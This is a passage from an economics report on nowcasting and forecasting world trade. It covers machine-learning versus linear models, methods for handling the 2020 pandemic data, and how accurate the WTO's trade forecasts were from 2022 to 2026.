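The errors for the next month, 1.7 points for world exports and 2.0 for EU imports, were about as small as those for the current month. This is hard to explain, because estimates normally get worse further ahead. Stamer reports choosing the series separately for each trade flow and horizon, but does not report choosing them again for each month of the test. If the lasso used the whole sample, later data influenced the choice, which would make the errors too small.

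The method also misses goods that travel by road, rail and air, and it captured only part of the fall in European imports in March and April 2020. Stamer attributes this to the pandemic hitting trucks and trains earlier and harder than ships. The model also assumes that ships unload a constant share of their cargo at each port. Port congestion could make this assumption wrong, because a ship waiting offshore for a week appears in the data every day without delivering anything.

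Estimates made earlier were less accurate. With ship data only up to the 15th of the month, the error for US imports rose from 1.4 to 2.3 points.

### Why machine learning lost in 2020 and won in 2021

Both IMF teams that used bank messages also compared eight forecasting methods. The three linear methods were ordinary regression, the lasso and ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. The other five were a decision tree, three ways of combining many trees, and support vector regression. The teams tested the methods on total world trade and on the exports and imports of 40 economies in the first paper and 60 in the second.

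| | 2020 paper | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training data end | May 2019 | August 2020 |
| Test period | June 2019 to May 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 |
| Share of series for which a linear method was best | about two-thirds | about one-third |
| Best method for world trade | ordinary regression | gradient boosting (trees) |
| Its error one month ahead | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Error of constant growth | 5.4 | 2.5 |

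Carton and colleagues concluded that the relationship between trade and its financing was probably linear, while Ghazaryan and colleagues concluded that the pandemic had made it strongly non-linear. A simpler possible explanation for both results is the way decision trees work.

A decision tree sorts months using a series of yes-or-no questions about the indicators, such as whether export orders are below 45. Each path through the questions ends in a *leaf*, and the forecast is the average outcome of the past months in that leaf. An average cannot be lower than its lowest value, so if trade never fell by more than 4% in any month of the training data, the tree cannot forecast a fall of 12%.

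A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees, so it has the same limit. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Its total can go slightly beyond past outcomes, but it gives the same forecast for every reading beyond its most extreme threshold. If its lowest threshold for export orders is 45, readings of 44 and 27 produce the same forecast.

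In the first contest, the training data ran from 2011 to May 2019 and contained no global slump, so the trees could not forecast the deepest monthly fall on record, which came in the test period. By the second contest, the trees had been trained on both the collapse and the start of the rebound, and the test year was much calmer, so they only had to interpolate.

The second contest is also weaker evidence for machine learning than it seems. If all eight methods were equally good, the three linear ones would be expected to come first for three-eighths of the series by chance, and they actually came first for about a third. In the first contest they came first for two-thirds, well above chance, but one worldwide collapse drove most of those series, so they are hardly separate evidence.

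The gain from gradient boosting was statistically significant for total world trade. But in November 2020, when trade was about to pass its previous peak, the linear regression correctly forecast a marked rise, while other machine-learning forecasts showed trade levelling off or falling again.

### Trees with equations inside

One way round the limit is to put an equation in each leaf in place of an average. The *macroeconomic random forest*, which the economist Philippe Goulet Coulombe proposed in 2020, works like this:

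yₜ = Xₜβₜ, where βₜ = F(Sₜ)

Trade growth yₜ depends on the indicators Xₜ through the coefficients βₜ, as in an ordinary regression, but the coefficients can change every month. A random forest F estimates them from variables Sₜ that describe the state of the economy.

Suppose the forest has estimated a coefficient of 0.5 for calm months and 0.8 for months when export orders are collapsing (invented numbers). If an indicator that never fell below −6 in the past drops to −15 as orders collapse, the forecast is 0.8 × −15, or −12%. The forecast can fall outside the range of past data because the equation is linear. But the coefficients still come from past months, so this model would also forecast poorly if a shock changed the relationship in an unprecedented way.

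Chinn, Meunier and Stumpner (2023), in *Nowcasting World Trade with Machine Learning*, compared the macroeconomic random forest with ordinary tree methods and several other techniques. The macroeconomic random forest had the smallest errors overall, while ordinary random forests and boosted trees mostly did worse than a simple regression. Similarly, in CPB's test on the financial crisis, the random forest did much worse than the Bayesian VAR.

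A version of gradient boosting that adds up small linear equations instead of trees came a close second. A sum of linear equations is itself linear, although Chinn and colleagues class the method as non-linear. Its good result therefore suggests that much of the advantage over trees came from the ability to extrapolate rather than from capturing complicated relationships.

### The three-step method

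Chinn and colleagues used the macroeconomic random forest as the last of three steps. They started with about 600 series, including export orders, port traffic, steel production, car registrations, share prices and exchange rates.

They first reduced these to 60 with least-angle regression, which selects the series most closely correlated with world trade, then the one most closely correlated with what is still unexplained, and so on. It selected some series that a forecaster would probably have skipped, such as Japanese steel production and Danish car registrations, because they added information that the others lacked.

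Next, they condensed the 60 series into a few factors with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages that capture most of their common movement. They then used the forest to estimate the relationship between the factors and trade.

The economists estimated year-on-year growth in CPB's world trade volume. For every month from January 2012 to April 2022, they repeated all three steps using only the months of data that a forecaster would have had at the time. Later data therefore could not influence the choice of indicators, as it may have done in the Kiel results. They made estimates as of the 1st, 11th and 21st of each month, covering the two previous months, the current month and the next month.

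To deal with the ragged edge, they shifted each late series forward so that its latest value counted as the current one. They had no data vintages and used figures downloaded in July 2022. They argue that trade statistics change little after publication, but this is doubtful for a crisis, since CPB made a large revision to its March 2020 figure.

On average, the method's RMSE was 26% lower than that of a common benchmark, a regression on factors from all the series, and 40% lower than that of an equation using only past trade. Choosing series in advance cut errors by 10% to 15%, condensing those series into factors cut errors by about another 10% to 15%, and replacing the regression with the forest cut errors by 15% to 20%. The method also beat a dynamic factor model at every horizon.

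The method beat the regression in both the normal months from 2012 to 2019 and the crisis months from January 2020 to April 2022, and its gains were larger in the crisis months. Chinn and colleagues published this comparison as ratios to the regression's error, which do not give the size of the errors in the pandemic.

Statistical tests support a more cautious conclusion. For estimates made on the 11th, the table shows the probability that the forest would do this well against each rival by luck if the two were equally accurate.

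| Month estimated | Past trade only | Regression on the same factors | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months ago | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Last month | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Current month | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Next month | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The random forest was no better than an ordinary regression on the same 60 series and factors at estimating trade in the current month, which is the nowcast in the strict sense. Its advantage was clearest for the month two months back, shortly before CPB published the official figure.

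*Nowcasting world trade in real time with machine learning* (2023), the economists' summary for the Banque de France's bulletin, includes a chart in which the estimates follow the pandemic collapse and rebound very closely. The economists made each estimate on the 21st of the month, about four days before CPB's release, when CPB had already published 11 of the 12 monthly changes that make up a year's growth. The typical error at that stage was below 1 percentage point, but it was about three times as large for estimates made three months earlier, which were the ones governments needed in the spring of 2020.

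### What to do with the months of 2020

Anyone who re-estimates a model after 2020 has to decide how to treat the pandemic data. Regressions minimise squared errors, so a month with an error 20 times the usual size can count as much as 400 ordinary months.

Suppose that in 100 ordinary months, trade changes by 0.5% for every 1% change in industrial production, and that production typically moves by 1%. In the next month, production falls by 20% and trade by 30%. Adding that one month to the regression raises the estimated coefficient from 0.5 to 1.3, so every later forecast for an ordinary month will overstate the change in trade.

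The IMF's equations for world trade also changed as new data arrived. In the version that uses only past trade, extending the data by thirteen months, from May 2020 to June 2021, raised the coefficient on the previous month's growth from 0.07 to 0.32 and lowered the coefficient on growth two months earlier from 0.25 to −0.06. In a version that includes current export orders, the coefficient on orders barely changed, from 0.0046 to 0.0047, because orders and trade collapsed and recovered together.

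Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri, in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* (2022), proposed letting the size of the shocks change. They added one term to the standard vector autoregression:

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ

The scale sₜ is 1 in every month before March 2020. The model estimates separate values for March, April and May, after which the scale shrinks back towards 1 at a steady rate. Dividing the equation by sₜ shows that each month gets a weight of 1/sₜ² in the estimation. If the extreme month in the example has a scale of 10, its weight is one-hundredth and the estimated coefficient is 0.54.

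Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song, in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2021), left the extreme months out of the estimation. They otherwise kept their model of 11 US economic series as it was before the pandemic. Its forecasts were poor for the second quarter of 2020, but after that they were about as good as the median professional forecast.

Leaving months out has the same effect on the coefficients as giving those months an infinitely large scale, so the two remedies usually lead to similar central forecasts. Lenza and Primiceri agreed that dropping the data may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients, but they objected to its effect on the forecast range. A model estimated without data from the spring of 2020 assumes that future shocks will be of ordinary size, so its range in the summer of 2020 would have been far too narrow. With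 a changing scale, the range starts wide and narrows as the shock fades.

Leaving the months out is easy and works for someone who needs a single number in a calm period. Someone who has to publish a range soon after a crash, as the WTO did in October 2020, has good reason to prefer the changing scale.

Neither method would have corrected the WTO's main error in 2020. Both assume that the shocks grew while the relationships between variables stayed the same, and Lenza and Primiceri's method scales the shocks to every variable by the same factor in a given month. But the pandemic hit services much harder than goods and changed the link between GDP and trade. A macroeconomic random forest can in principle handle this, because it can give the pandemic months their own coefficients without changing those for normal months. However, it would have had to estimate those coefficients from a single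 episode.

Excluding the pandemic months from the data also removes rare information. The tree-based methods in the second IMF contest could do well only because their training data included the collapse. A model trained without those months will probably forecast better in an ordinary year but worse in another sudden stop.

### The methods in 2026

Researchers have refined these methods but have not agreed on one. Chinn and colleagues published the three-step method in the *Journal of Forecasting* in 2026. Jackson and Rivera Greenwood's regional factor model, from the same year, leaves the pandemic out of the estimation, as Schorfheide and Song did. The two studies have different targets and test periods, so neither shows which model is better.

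The newest candidates are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Economists cannot judge them by their forecasts of past periods, because their training text may already include the official figures. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) therefore tests them only on indicators that statistical agencies have not yet published. This is a stricter safeguard than the simulated vintages in most trade studies, which still contain revised data. But it cannot show how a language model would have handled April 2020, because the training text of any current model covers what happened next.

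## The WTO's forecasts in the shocks of 2022 to 2026

After 2021 the WTO had to forecast trade through four more shocks: the war in Ukraine, high inflation, the American tariff increases of 2025 and the war in the Middle East in 2026. Its forecasts were too high in 2022 and 2023, but too low in 2025 and probably in 2026. If the errors of 2020 had come from a lasting tendency to expect too much damage, these later forecasts should all have been too low.

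The table shows the WTO's forecasts of growth in the volume of goods trade, in percent, with errors in percentage points. All the actual growth figures come from the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (March 2026), so that every year uses the same data vintage.

| Year | Forecast the October before | Forecast in spring | Forecast in October | Outturn | Spring error | October error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
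| 2022 | +4.7 | +3.0 | +3.5 | +2.3 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| 2023 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| 2024 | +3.3 | +2.6 | +2.7 | +2.7 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2025 | +3.0 | −0.2 | +2.4 | +4.6 | +4.8 | +2.2 |
| 2026 | +0.5 | +1.9 | +3.9 | | | |
| 2027 | +4.1 | | | | | |

### 2022: the war in Ukraine

Less than two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the WTO cut its 2022 forecasts for growth in world trade from 4.7% to 3.0% and in world GDP from 4.1% to 2.8%, according to BusinessWorld's *WTO slashes global trade growth forecast to 3% on Russia-Ukraine war* (2022). Its model included the destruction of infrastructure, higher trade costs, the sanctions on Russia, and weaker spending elsewhere as companies and households lost confidence. The WTO warned that its estimates were less certain than usual and that trade growth could range from 0.5% to 5.5%, as GTR's *WTO slashes trade outlook as Russia-Ukraine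 conflict puts fragile recovery at risk* (2022) reported.

The error in the total was small, but the regional forecasts were less accurate. The WTO expected the imports of Russia and neighbouring states to fall by 12%, but they fell by 6%. The WTO's *Trade in a year of polycrisis* (2023) explains that the economies most exposed to the war found other suppliers, and that prices rose less than feared. However, Asia's imports shrank slightly in a year when China's strict COVID-19 controls disrupted production and shipping.

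In October 2022 the WTO raised its forecast of world trade growth in 2022 to 3.5%, according to UN News' *WTO anticipates sharp slowdown in world trade growth in 2023* (2022). The revision made the forecast less accurate, because trade then fell more than expected in the fourth quarter.

### 2023: a forecast of growth and a fall

All four of the WTO's forecasts for 2023 were for growth. It forecast 3.4% in April 2022, 1.0% in October 2022 and 1.7% in April 2023. By then commodity prices had come down and export orders were picking up, although the WTO still expected inflation and rising interest rates to hold back demand. In October 2023 it cut the forecast to 0.8%, mostly because it expected less growth in North America and Asia, according to the World Economic Forum's *The WTO has downgraded expectations of global trade in 2023* (2023). Trade fell in 2023, by 1.2% on the first estimate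 and 0.9% on the latest.

The WTO's largest mistake was about Europe, where it admitted to a "big misestimation", as GTR's *Global trade set to bounce back after sluggish 2023* (2024) reported. Ralph Ossa, then the WTO's chief economist, told AFP that high energy prices and inflation had reduced demand for manufactured goods, according to Khaleej Times' *WTO eyes global trade rebound but warns of risks* (2024). The European Union accounted for 30% of world goods trade but only 24% of world GDP, so its weakness hurt trade more than output. The WTO later estimated that Europe accounted for 1.9 percentage points of a 2.0% fall in world imports.

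In April 2023 the WTO based its trade forecast on world GDP growth of 2.4% that year, but it now estimates that GDP grew 2.9%. This is the reverse of 2020, when GDP fell further than in the WTO's optimistic scenario and trade fell less. In both years the error came from the assumed link between GDP and trade.

The trade data were also unreliable. By October 2024 the European Union had revised down its trade volumes as far back as 2020. This helped lower the WTO's index of world trade for 2023 from 119.1 to 115.9 (2015 = 100), according to the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2024). This 2.7% cut was larger than most of the forecast errors in the table.

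The revisions changed how accurate earlier forecasts appeared. In April 2022 the WTO forecast growth of 3.0% for that year, and it first estimated actual growth at 2.7%. In April 2024 it reported 3.0%, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2024), so the forecast looked exactly right. Six months later it reported 2.2%, so the forecast looked 0.8 points too high. By then, growth in 2021 had also been revised down, from the 9.8% first reported to 9.0%.

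### 2024: regional errors that cancelled out

The WTO's forecasts for 2024 were almost exactly right for the world but not for its regions. In April it expected Asia to contribute 45% of a 2.9% rise in world exports, or about 1.3 percentage points. By October it had raised Asia's contribution to 2.8 points of a 3.3% rise. It expected Europe to add slightly to world import growth, but Europe's imports fell by 2.0%. It also expected Africa's exports to grow by 5.3%, the fastest of any region, but they fell by 2.0%.

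### 2025: the American tariffs

In April 2025, after the United States raised its tariffs, the WTO forecast that goods trade would fall by 0.2% that year. Six months earlier it had forecast growth of 3.0%. It expected the largest declines in North America, with exports down 12.6% and imports down 9.6%.

Instead, American companies rushed to import goods before the tariffs took effect. In August the WTO raised its forecast to 0.9%, mainly because of this early buying, according to its update, which the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics reprinted in its newsletter as *Frontloading, measured responses cushion tariff impact in 2025* (2025). American imports had jumped by 14% in the first quarter and dropped by 16% in the second. The WTO expected the rest of the correction to come in the second half of the year and in 2026.

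In October it raised the forecast again, to 2.4%, according to the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2025). Goods trade had grown by 4.9% in the first half of the year compared with a year earlier, so the forecast implied almost no growth in the second half:

2 × 2.4 − 4.9 = −0.1

North America's imports had grown by 9.4% in the first half, and the WTO forecast a fall of 4.9% for the year. By the same calculation, the forecast implied that imports in the second half would be about 19% lower than a year earlier.

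The WTO expected companies to run down the stocks they had built up, as it had feared in October 2020. The evidence for a large build-up was mixed. Demand for warehouses had surged, but the WTO noted that recorded inventories had changed little compared with the jump in imports. About a third of that jump was precious metals. The WTO also judged that some of the early buying would not reverse in 2025 or 2026 because companies and households had bought durable goods to use, not to stock.

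Trade grew by 4.6% in 2025, which implies growth of about 4.3% in the second half. North American imports and exports each rose by 3.1%, which was 8 percentage points above the October forecast for imports and 6.2 points above the forecast for exports. North America buys about 18% of the world's imports and supplies about 13% of its exports, so these two errors account for about half of the error in the October forecast for world trade. Asia's exports grew by 9.5%, compared with a forecast of 5.3%, and this difference accounts for much of the rest.

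The WTO gave two main explanations. The tariffs did less damage than expected because the United States suspended many of them until August, few countries retaliated, and exemptions kept the rates that importers paid below the official ones. Companies also bought large quantities of chips, servers and other equipment for artificial intelligence (AI). The WTO estimated that these goods accounted for almost half of the growth in goods trade.

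Spending on AI equipment also changes the link between GDP and trade. Imports make up about 36% of the value of investment, 28% of consumption and 12% of government spending. Within investment, the import share is 70% to 90% for AI equipment and below 2% for construction. If companies spend $100 on servers instead of buildings, total investment stays the same but imports rise by about $70 to $90. An equation that predicts imports from GDP alone cannot account for this change, just as it could not account for the shift from services to goods in 2020.

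### The 4.1% baseline

In March 2026 the WTO pointed out that actual growth of 4.6% was close to the 4.1% baseline projection behind its October forecast of 2.4%. The October report called the 2.4% "tariff-adjusted". For services, the WTO used a baseline without the tariffs and a forecast adjusted for their effects. If it treated goods the same way, the tariffs and the uncertainty they caused lowered the forecast by 1.7 percentage points. It is unclear whether this adjustment also included the expected reversal of early buying.

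The episode resembles April 2020, when the WTO used its time-series equations, which predicted a much steeper fall in trade, instead of the CGE model's trade figures. In both cases its economists had a milder figure that proved closer to the actual outcome.

In 2020 both figures described the same lockdown, whereas in 2025 the milder figure left out the tariffs, so it was not a forecast for a year in which the United States was imposing them. An adjustment was reasonable, but the WTO's was too large for the total to be accurate.

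The baseline was also accurate partly by luck. Trade growth ended up 0.5 points above it, so if the tariffs reduced growth by 1.7 points, other forces must have added 2.2 points that the baseline did not include. If the tariffs reduced growth by only 0.5 points, other forces added 1 point. The annual total does not show which case is closer to the truth, although the WTO's explanation suggests that it overestimated the tariffs' effect and underestimated AI spending.

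### 2026: the war in the Middle East

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped. In March the WTO forecast that goods trade would grow by 1.9% that year, up from the 0.5% it had forecast in October.

Unlike in 2025, the WTO left the shock out of its main figure. The 1.9% was based on GDP forecasts made before the war, and the WTO added separate cases:

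| Case for 2026 | Goods trade growth |
|---|---|
| Baseline, without the war's effect on energy prices | 1.9% |
| Oil and gas prices stay high all year | 1.4% |
| Short war and continued strong AI spending | 2.4% |
| High energy prices and strong AI spending | about 1.9% |

For the high-price case, the economists assumed a path for oil and gas prices and lowered their GDP forecasts to match, cutting forecast world growth from 2.8% to 2.5%. They changed their forecast for Europe's exports from 0.5% growth to a 0.6% fall. They raised their forecast for imports by Russia and neighbouring states from a 2.0% fall to 1.4% growth, because those countries earn more when oil is expensive.

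On 8 October the WTO raised its forecast for merchandise trade growth in 2026 to 3.9%, according to the Associated Press article *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (2026). It raised its 2027 forecast to 4.1%, from 2.6% in March. It explained that supply chains had adapted to the disruption in energy and fertilizer markets and that AI-related goods had accounted for 47% of trade growth in the first half of the year.

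The new forecast is 1.5 percentage points above the most favourable case of March. The four March cases covered a range of only 1 point, while the WTO's ranges were 5 points wide in April 2022 and more than 7 points wide in April 2024 (−1.6% to 5.8%). Actual growth fell within both of those earlier ranges. Each case in March 2026 showed the effect of changing one or two assumptions, so together they gave little indication of how far growth might be from 1.9%.

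The October forecast implies that goods trade will grow faster in the second half of 2026 than in the first, whereas those of 2020 and 2025 assumed a stall. Goods trade grew by 3.5% in the first half, so it has to grow by about 4.3% in the second to reach the 3.9% forecast for the year. The forecast may still be too low, since the World Bank expects growth of more than 5%.

The WTO's errors for 2025 and 2026 are adding up, as they did in 2020 and 2021. In October 2025 it thought early buying had mostly delayed the slowdown from 2025 to 2026, and its forecasts for the two years put trade in 2026 only 2.9% above its 2024 level. Based on the 2025 outturn and the latest forecast for 2026, trade would be 8.7% above that level.

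### Services

The WTO began to forecast the volume of services trade in April 2025. It forecast growth that year of 4.0% with the tariffs and 5.1% without them. In October it raised the tariff-adjusted forecast to 4.6%, but actual growth was 5.3%. As with goods, the baseline that ignored the tariffs was closest.

In 2026 the war slowed growth in services trade more than the WTO expected. Between 28 February and 9 March, airlines cancelled more than 40,000 of the 72,000 flights scheduled to and from the Middle East. In March the WTO forecast that services trade would grow 4.8% that year, or 4.1% if the war slowed GDP growth and continued to disrupt transport and travel. In October it cut the forecast to 3.3% (焦 2026, *世贸组织上调2026年全球货物贸易增长预期*, Xinhua). It expects growth of 6.4% in 2027.

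The March cases were therefore too pessimistic about goods and too optimistic about services, as the CGE model had been in 2020. Services figures can also be revised substantially. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the WTO raised its estimate of services growth in 2024 from 6.8% to 7.8%, a larger change than the error in its October forecast for 2025.

### Changes in how the WTO forecasts

Some of the notable changes in the recent reports began earlier. In October 2020 the WTO had already estimated how much new lockdowns or a vaccine would change trade. By March 2026 it was publishing a full set of regional trade and GDP figures for the high-price case.

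It also added more timely data. For some countries, the 2024 forecasts used *mixed-data sampling* (MIDAS), a regression that relates a quarterly or annual series to indicators that arrive more often, such as container traffic and measures of financial risk. In its simplest form, for a quarterly series and one monthly indicator, it is:

yₜ = α + β(w₁x₁ₜ + w₂x₂ₜ + w₃x₃ₜ) + εₜ

Here yₜ is trade growth in quarter t, and x₁ₜ, x₂ₜ and x₃ₜ are the indicator's readings in its three months. The weights w add up to 1, and economists usually make them follow a simple curve, which leaves few numbers to estimate even when the indicator is daily. α and β are ordinary coefficients, and εₜ is the unexplained part. A regression like this can detect a turn in trade before it appears in the official figures, but it can't predict whether a burst of early buying will reverse next year.

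The WTO has also become more open about its revisions. The October 2025 report compares its forecasts with those of April and gives four reasons why forecast growth for 2025 and 2026 combined was 0.6 points higher: strong trade in AI goods, a better economy, early purchases that would not reverse, and less harm from tariffs and uncertainty. The last reason accounted for less than 0.2 points. The March 2026 report printed the 2.4% forecast beside the 4.6% outturn and explained the difference.

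### The record since 2022

The table compares the forecast errors for 2022 to 2025 with those that Nee calculated for 2010 to 2017. The last row shows the errors from forecasting 2.4% every year, which is about the average growth from 2015 to 2021 in the WTO's 2023 figures.

| | MAE | RMSE | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO, spring, 2010–17 | 1.8 | 2.2 | |
| WTO, October, 2010–17 | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
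| WTO, spring, 2022–25 | 2.1 | 2.8 | +0.4 |
| WTO, October, 2022–25 | 1.3 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| 2.4% every year, 2022–25 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.2 |

The WTO's spring forecasts have been only slightly less accurate than before the pandemic. Their average error is close to zero because the forecasts for 2022 and 2023 were too high and the one for 2025 was much too low. This is evidence against a constant bias toward pessimism, but four years are too few to rule out a small one.

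The October forecasts have deteriorated much more. Their average error has roughly quadrupled, and an extra half-year of data no longer helps as much as it did in the 2010s. In 2022 and 2025, the WTO misjudged trade in the last months of the year, and in 2023 it missed how weak Europe was.

The simple rule was more accurate than the spring forecasts and slightly less accurate than the October ones. Without 2025, however, the average error is 1.1 points for the spring forecasts and 1.2 for the rule.

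The GDP forecasts behind the spring trade forecasts show a more consistent bias.

| | GDP forecast in spring | GDP outturn | GDP error | Trade error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.8 | 3.4 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| 2023 | 2.4 | 2.9 | +0.5 | −2.6 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | 2.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 2.9 | +0.7 | +4.8 |

GDP growth was higher than forecast in all four years, partly because statisticians later revised it upward. These errors of about half a point cannot explain errors in the trade forecasts that ranged from −2.6 to +4.8 points. Since 2022, as in 2020, most of the error has come from misjudging the ratio of trade growth to GDP growth. That ratio was below zero in 2023 and about 1.6 in 2025, although GDP grew by 2.9% in both years.
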